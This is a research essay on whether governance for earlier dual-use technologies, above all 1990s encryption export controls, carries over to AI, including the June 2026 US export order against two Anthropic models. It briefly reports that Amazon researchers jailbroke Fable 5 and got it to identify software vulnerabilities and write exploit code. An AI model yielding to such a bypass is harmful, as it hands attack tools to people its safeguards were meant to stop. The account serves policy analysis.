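# Do governance institutions built for earlier dual-use technologies transfer to AI?

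## The question and the four earlier regimes

A dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses, but people can also use it to cause serious harm. Over the past fifty years, governments and scientists have built institutions to manage several such technologies, including recombinant DNA, encryption, nanotechnology and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. They now face the same task with artificial intelligence (AI) and must decide how much of that earlier work they can reuse.

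A government facing a new technology can use its existing agencies and laws, model new bodies on old ones, or draw only general lessons from earlier cases about what tends to succeed. These options differ considerably in speed and cost. Officials can invoke an existing law within days, whereas a new agency usually takes years to set up. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, asked which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI and what problems AI poses that the others did not. There was little practical experience to draw on then, but there was more by late 2026.

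### Regimes, capacity and transfer

A regime is the set of laws, bodies, procedures and shared expectations that govern one technology. For example, the American regime for encryption in the 1980s consisted of export regulations, an understanding with university researchers about security review of their work, and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the US agency that handles signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects government communications.

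Capacity means what a regime can do in practice. It includes trained staff, procedures, facilities and trusted contacts as well as legal powers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test the strongest AI models for dangerous abilities and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. This may be an overstatement, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a much smaller office in the Commerce Department, also tests models. Still, training code-breakers takes longer than passing a law, which a legislature can do in a week.

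Transfer from an older regime to AI can take the form of reuse, copying or lesson-drawing.

Reuse means that a government applies the same body or legal power to AI. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, said it was disabling access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend their use by all foreign nationals. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified its most likely source as the 2018 export control act, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of dual-use goods.

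Copying means basing the design of a new AI body or rule on an older one. For example, Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The AI levels require stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities.

Lesson-drawing carries over a conclusion about what works, but no agency or statute. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) concluded from the history of encryption that policymakers should be wary of controls that depend on limiting the distribution of software or other things people can copy.

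The term comes from political science, where it has a wider sense that includes copying. Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, described a process that starts with a search for programmes in effect in other places or at other times, and ends with an estimate of what would happen if a government adopted one of them. Rose added that a lesson is not guaranteed to be both desirable and practical.

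### The four regimes

**Recombinant DNA.** Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published an open letter asking for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments. They feared that bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics, or that harmless microbes might pick up genes that cause cancer. Participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, proposed containment rules in February 1975, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that drew on them. NIH's power came from its grants, so the guidelines covered the researchers it funded. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes the many accounts that treat the episode as scientists governing themselves. It points to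 cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' review board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and the council then passed an ordinance with requirements beyond the federal ones.

**Encryption.** Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government business. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, and NSA officials feared that its spread abroad would cut off their sources of intelligence. The government classed encryption products as munitions and blocked exports of the strongest. According to Vermeer, the regime worked as long as researchers and companies accepted its purpose, but that acceptance faded once banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption themselves. Within a few years of a critical National Academies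 report in 1996, most export restrictions were gone.

**Nanotechnology** is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. It became a subject of policy around 2000, when the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across its agencies. Some early commentators worried about tiny self-copying machines, but regulators focused more on whether very small particles might damage lungs or ecosystems in ways that the same substances in bulk do not. No single body was in charge. Coordination offices steered research money, and regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency relied on existing chemicals law and asked companies to report voluntarily on what they made.

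**Gain-of-function research** gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. It became a public controversy in 2011, when people learned that teams in the Netherlands and the United States had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the viruses would escape from the laboratory and that the published papers would serve as instructions. A US federal advisory board first asked for key details to be removed and later accepted revised papers. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this research, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review of grant proposals. As with recombinant DNA, the government controlled the research mainly through public funding.

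### The nuclear comparison

Writers on AI governance turn to nuclear technology at least as often as to any of these four. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear field for guidance on AI. The comparison is usually based on the size of the possible harm, along with dual use and strategic rivalry between states. Many of the works discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

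The same literature lists large differences. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about what will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a sound argument for learning from earlier institutions but a much weaker one for copying them, and Hatz reports that many of the works reviewed reject directly replicating any existing institution.

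*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It covers the purpose, core powers and structure of each, as well as cases in which parties broke the rules.

### AI models in late 2026

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and suitable computers can run it. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and sends users only the answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

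In December 2026 VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies have not broken it, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Part of US policy towards such models is not public. An executive order of June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models.

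### What decides whether a control can work

Broad analogies, such as calling AI "the new" nuclear power, do little to settle which controls would suit it. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues that they fail to isolate the properties the comparison depends on, and so can lead regulators to apply old remedies to a technology that works differently. It is more useful to compare technologies feature by feature, as Vermeer did for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer's table leaves out AI, so the last column below adds it, as of late 2026.

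| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes for frontier models; much lower for work on published weights |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips and data centres, but not published weights |

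Vermeer's "No" for genetic engineering under dual use looks odd, since on the ordinary meaning of the term the entry should be "Yes". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* counts biological engineering among the standard dual-use cases because it could help make weapons. Vermeer's entry describes policy at the time of Asilomar, when the discussion was about accidents, and sets weapons work aside as a separate subject.

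#### Physical and copyable assets

A regime can count, guard and inspect uranium or virus cultures, but algorithms are harder to contain. Vermeer found that US export controls failed to stop encryption software, and knowledge of encryption, from spreading to people determined to have it. AI has both physical assets, such as chips, and digital ones, such as model weights. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed would control advanced chips much as the nuclear regime controls fissile material, since chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a rival who obtains a model's finished weights does not need the chips that trained it.

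A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Controls on weights may also be open to legal challenge. Free-speech claims weakened the controls on encryption software, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

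Hosted models fall partly on each side of this division. Their weights are as easy to copy as any file, but while the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can shut users out, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A copy of an encryption program in the 1990s kept working whatever its author or the government wanted. The encryption precedent is therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to hosted ones, at least until someone steals their weights.

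#### The cost of entry

When few can afford to develop a technology, a government has few parties to watch. In 2024 Vermeer grouped AI with nuclear technology as a field with an extremely high threshold of equipment and expertise. That threshold still applies to developing frontier models in late 2026, but not to using them once their weights are published, because anyone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training. Most recombinant DNA work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary laboratories, which is one reason that regime relied on local committees and researchers' cooperation.

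#### Public and private developers

States developed nuclear weapons, and public grants paid for much of the early recombinant DNA work. The NIH guidelines took much of their force from NIH's ability to attach conditions to its grants. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not depend on research grants, so a rule that binds only grant-holders would largely miss them. Vermeer lists private leadership as something AI and genetic engineering have in common, but this fits the biotechnology industry of later decades better than the university laboratories of 1976.

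#### Agreement on the risk

Vermeer gives this feature more weight than any other, arguing that the first recombinant DNA pause held because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on a narrow set of safety problems. A public call in 2023 to pause AI development had no such agreement behind it, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In June, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities behind the government's order as minor and common to other models. But in December, the White House publicised a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on weaknesses in encryption. Companies and government can evidently agree on a specific technical danger, but this falls well short of agreement about AI as a whole.

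Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on the kind of AI. Arrangements like the nuclear ones might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on controllable physical assets. AI that poses little risk could follow the internet, where the government left most decisions to private bodies. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific organisations build shared rules, and advises caution about the encryption model. In late 2026, the training of frontier models fits the nuclear category fairly well, while open-weight models, once published, come closer to the dangerous but cheap category, so a single precedent is unlikely to suit both.

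### Three questions for each institution

Likeness between two technologies does not show that an institution has moved from one to the other. For that, three questions need an answer in each case:

1. Does the institution still exist, with staff and powers?
2. Has anyone used it on AI?
3. Did it achieve there what its users wanted?

The first matters most for reuse, because a government cannot send models for review to an office that has closed, even though a design or a lesson can outlive the body it came from. The second separates practice from proposals, which are far more common. The third is usually the hardest, as the June 2026 order shows. The export power existed, and the government used it. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, after a review of the national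 security concerns. Anthropic had linked the order to reported methods of bypassing its models' safeguards, but the government had published neither its reasons nor the steps that would satisfy it. Outsiders could see that the restrictions lasted eighteen days, but they had little way to judge whether the models were any safer by the end.

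## How encryption export controls worked and why they were relaxed

Until the end of 1996, the United States regulated exports of strong encryption under the same law as exports of tanks and missiles. The State Department kept the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act and had to approve the export of any item on it. The Commerce Department ran a milder system for dual-use goods, so the main question for a software company was which department's list covered its product.

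The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a critical report that preceded the end of most restrictions, describes this system in detail. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption to protect its intelligence sources. It also wanted to watch and influence the commercial market, and licensing helped because every applicant had to explain how its product worked. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign communications, so the controls could achieve their aims without stopping the technology.

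### How a company got permission to export

A company with a new product first asked the State Department which export control list covered it. The NSA assessed how the export would affect national security. Mass-market software qualified for a faster review if it used RC2 or RC4, two commercial encryption methods, with a 40-bit key. The State Department sent the company test data and a random key, and the company used its product to encrypt the data and returned the result. If the result was correct, the product moved to the Commerce Department's list, and the company could generally sell it abroad without asking again.

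The quick route also set a 512-bit limit on the second, public-key system that programs often use to agree on the key for a conversation. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same protection, so 512 bits was weak too. These conditions were in a State Department document that officials could change without public comment, not in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations.

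Anything stronger usually needed a State Department licence. The applicant had to name the foreign recipient and the intended use, and write the restrictions on use and resale into the sales contract. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and the applicant could not challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent.

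Some customers had an easier time. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their own foreign offices, though approval could be slow. One company that wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices was still waiting after more than a year, although its government contacts had called approval a formality.

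Officials and companies gave the National Research Council different accounts of the process. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, within a few weeks at most. Companies said they did not apply when the NSA had already told them a product would be rejected, and that the official figures left out the months they spent negotiating changes to the design. Both accounts could be accurate, which makes the approval rate a poor measure of how restrictive the system was.

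### What counted as an export

Mailing a disk to another country was clearly an export, but the rules were much less clear about the internet. The council's committee found no formal document that said who had exported a program if someone in California put it on a public server and someone in France downloaded it. It did find a 1994 letter in which a State Department official appeared to accept either of two precautions. The server could block computers outside the United States and Canada, or the program could be put in a file whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice restricting its use to those two countries.

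The controls also covered knowledge. A written description of an encryption algorithm counted as "technical data", and explaining it to a foreigner could require approval even inside the United States. Export lawyers now use the term "deemed export" for the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. Teachers were unsure whether they could lecture on cryptography to foreign graduate students. The government rarely enforced this part of the rules, but violating it still carried legal risk.

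The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over products that contained no encryption, if the products had an interface for users to add their own. Until February 1996, Americans needed a temporary export licence to take encryption software abroad on a laptop. The government had promised to fix this two years earlier.

### What the key lengths meant

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. On average, a searcher finds the key after trying half of them.

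The table below shows how long a full key search would take at two speeds from 1996. The slower speed is that of a single $83,000 graphics computer. The faster speed is based on an estimate, apparently by the NSA, that one machine could search all 56-bit keys in under 453 days. The cryptographers Blaze and Diffie cited this estimate in a reply and added that fairly cheap computers would soon be as fast.

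| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys per second | At 1.84 billion keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 10 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 453 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 5.9 × 10²¹ years |

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, publicly showed that encryption within the 40-bit export limit could be broken. He decrypted an order form that a user had sent through Netscape's web browser in its secure mode. Finding the key took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single graphics computer. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

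The next step up was 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. In June 1997 volunteers using thousands of computers linked over the internet found a DES key, less than five months after the company RSA set the challenge. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Six months later the same machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers found one in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

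Specialists had expected this. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. Keys of a fixed length become easier to break as computers improve, and the government raised the export limit too slowly to keep up.

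### How the system came apart

#### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies soon spread abroad. By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

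Another dispute concerned Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code. The State Department allowed exports of the book but not of a disk with the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

The National Research Council was more sympathetic than most commentators to the officials' reasoning, which was that twenty million copies of a good program abroad might hurt US intelligence even if two would not, and that having to type in code from a book is an added obstacle because people make mistakes. But the committee still concluded that the regime looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

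#### Clipper and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the feature that gave investigators access. Few people bought Clipper devices, and foreign customers had an obvious reason not to, since the US government would hold the keys.

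The administration then used export rules to promote the same idea. In August 1995 it offered easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held a copy of the keys. When it eased controls in late 1996, it again favoured products with a key recovery feature. The administration retreated from those requirements in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

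#### The 1996 report and the move to Commerce

The National Research Council recommended that US policy promote the wide use of cryptography, but it did not call for an end to export controls. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the committee wanted the government to make 56-bit DES easy to export, raise that threshold as technology improved, and not push key escrow aggressively.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The government relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally in 1998, the year a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The government also made stronger products easier to export to insurance companies and the subsidiaries of American firms.

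#### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

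Bernstein won in the district court and again before a Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government argued that it was regulating what code does, because source code can control a computer. The majority held that this practical function did not remove the constitutional protection, because programmers write source code for other people to read and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations.

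The judges objected most to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, which put almost no limit on their discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The ruling therefore left room for a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review.

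The case did not settle whether code is speech, though people often cite it as if it had. The appeal court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed its regulations before that hearing, and the appeal court sent the case back in April 2000. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Another federal appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

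#### The 2000 rules, and what they kept

In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The regulations took effect in January 2000. By then the government was facing the court case, public demonstrations of broken keys, and companies that needed secure products for online commerce. No single pressure clearly explains the change.

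Some controls remained under the 2000 rules. Companies still had to submit many products for review and report some of their foreign sales. The rules still banned exports to countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, and required a licence for some sales to foreign governments. People could post source code publicly without a review, but they had to send the government a copy or the web address.

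Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, and some exporters must still submit products for classification or file regular reports. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Most companies now have to do some paperwork instead of getting permission, but the legal authority for the controls is still in place.

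### Did the controls work?

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Free programs were available online, but they were less convenient, and corporate customers wanted support from an established supplier.

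This evidence has limits. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where sales were unrestricted, so low demand may explain much of the delay. Major powers built their own systems, which American export rules could not affect. A survey by Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide by March 1996, but the committee examined the literature for some of the foreign ones and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted single-character keys. The controls probably did more to keep encryption out of ordinary products than to keep it from the governments that US intelligence most wanted to watch.

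The cost to American companies is hard to determine. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Some losses are clear. For example, a Swiss company won a contract to supply encryption for an American bank's branch in China after the State Department delayed the export over China's human rights record. In many other cases, nobody could tell whether a customer had chosen a foreign product because of its encryption or its price.

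The controls also weakened security inside the United States, although they placed no limits on domestic sales. Companies preferred to make one version for all markets. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops, but far more people used the 40-bit version, which was easier to get because they could download it. Even the FBI, which favoured limits on encryption, told the committee that export controls might have slowed its spread at home.

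### The flaws of 2015

Some of the damage appeared only after the restrictions had gone. To comply with the 1990s rules, the designers of the protocols that secure web connections had included weak "export-grade" options with 512-bit keys. Many servers kept supporting them so that old software could still connect. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post on the first of the resulting attacks, explains that engineers had thought this harmless because they believed that almost no servers still offered the weak options and that modern browsers would choose stronger ones anyway.

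*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) studied how software handled encrypted connections and exposed the FREAK attack. An attacker between a browser and a website asks the site for an export-grade key. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never requested one. The attacker can then factor the 512-bit number behind the key and read the traffic. In March 2015, more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered such keys, including the NSA's public website.

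A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Both can then calculate the same key from *gᵃᵇ*, but an eavesdropper must first recover *a* or *b*, which is extremely slow if *p* is large enough.

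Cryptographers already knew that most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime *p*, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against every site with the same prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that an attacker could force 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains to use weak 512-bit primes, and that two primes served 92% of these vulnerable sites. After a week of calculation for each prime, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys.

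Server operators share the blame, since they could have switched off the old options years earlier, but those options existed only because of the export rules. Vermeer links the same practice to vulnerabilities that researchers in 2023 found in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries.

### What remained for later use

The Commerce Department's licensing agency remained after the dispute and is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It kept its licensing staff, a control list that can cover software as well as goods, and a definition of export that includes releases to foreigners inside the United States.

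The encryption controls also inherited an exception for published material. In 1980 the State Department said that researchers could publish cryptographic information within the United States without approval, but needed approval to disclose technical data to foreigners in a talk or an informal discussion. It added that its rules did not require anyone to submit papers for review before publication. The NSA was then pursuing such reviews separately with universities. The Commerce Department's 1996 rules exempted printed source code but still covered the same code on a disk or online. The 2000 rules largely removed that difference for publicly available code.

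Trust between researchers and the government did not recover so easily. Companies had told the National Research Council that they kept their criticism private because they feared for their next licence application, and the judges in *Bernstein* cited this as evidence of self-censorship. The NSA often got the blame even for the State Department's refusals. Vermeer describes lasting animosity towards the agency, made worse by later attempts to insert back doors into encryption standards.

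## Export control law applied to AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which still licenses encryption exports, is also the main American agency for controlling exports of AI technology. It does this under an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. Until 2026, it used these regulations on AI almost entirely by controlling chip exports. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to control who could use a finished model, and it is still unclear whether the regulations allow this.

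### Chips since 2022

Since October 2022, BIS has been expanding controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls are meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power needed for frontier models. Chips suit the older licensing system well because an exporter can name the buyer and destination in an application, and an inspector can later visit the data centre to check whether the chips are there.

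US policy has changed direction more than once. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) noted that the Trump administration had relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 per cent tariff on them. Congress was meanwhile working on a bill that would make companies verify where their chips were.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the chips, but they could rent time on chips in another country's data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million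 units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of chip power. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt from this requirement.

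Evidence on what the chip controls have achieved is mostly qualitative. Chatham House concluded that they seem to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. But smuggling is reportedly widespread, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals, helped by better memory management and synthetic training data. DeepSeek's success does not mean that the controls had no effect, because a company that works so hard to save computing power is probably short of it. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the chips had been freely available.

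Enforcement is a weak point. In 2024 Commerce Department investigators began examining whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had routed Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the case had moved to the Justice Department and that no charges were public as of 1 December 2026. The Commerce Department says it acted properly. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to enforce his department's controls. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China.

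### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt to put AI models themselves on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and added a category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

Under this design, the controlled item was a file, and a company that sent the file abroad would have exported it in the ordinary sense. People who only used a hosted model would not have needed a licence.

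Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS also planned a formal notice and a replacement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

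BIS took eighteen months to issue the formal notice, and removed category 4E091 only in the chip rule of November 2026. In June 2026, therefore, the regulations still contained an entry for closed model weights that BIS had disowned more than a year earlier. When the government decided to restrict a model, it used a different power.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

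Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials about the research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who heard about it, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.

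The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak was narrow, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of it, and the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known.

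At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), based on a copy Bloomberg obtained, quotes the demand for "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

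Two weeks later the department partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

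Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it kept consulting the government about which other partners could have the model.

### The "is informed" letter and the provisions behind it

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Just Security noted that BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

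Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, so lawyers could see which provisions he had cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found problems with how he used them.

The first provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence body or serve its work. It applies to a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's order also covered citizens of American allies, and he did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models.

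The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the department had never before used this provision against a commercially available AI model. It fits the order better, because the statute's example of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence. But the same section sets out a process for identifying such technologies. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what authority the department had skipped it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

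### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Both provisions concern exports. They could stop people from using Fable 5 only if using it counts as an export, and the argument that it does has three premises:

1. The model is software or technology that the regulations cover.
2. A person who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received that software or technology.
3. If that person is abroad, the transfer is an export. If the person is a foreign national in the United States, it is a deemed export.

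Few dispute that the regulations can cover a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". The regulations make an exception for software that is already widely available, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence would be awkward, because claiming that answering prompts is enough to publish a model makes it harder to argue that doing so does not release it.

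If the second premise is true, the third follows from the regulations' definitions, so the dispute is about the second. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, so the question is whether a hosted model's answer releases any part of the model itself.

#### Potential access, cloud services and object code

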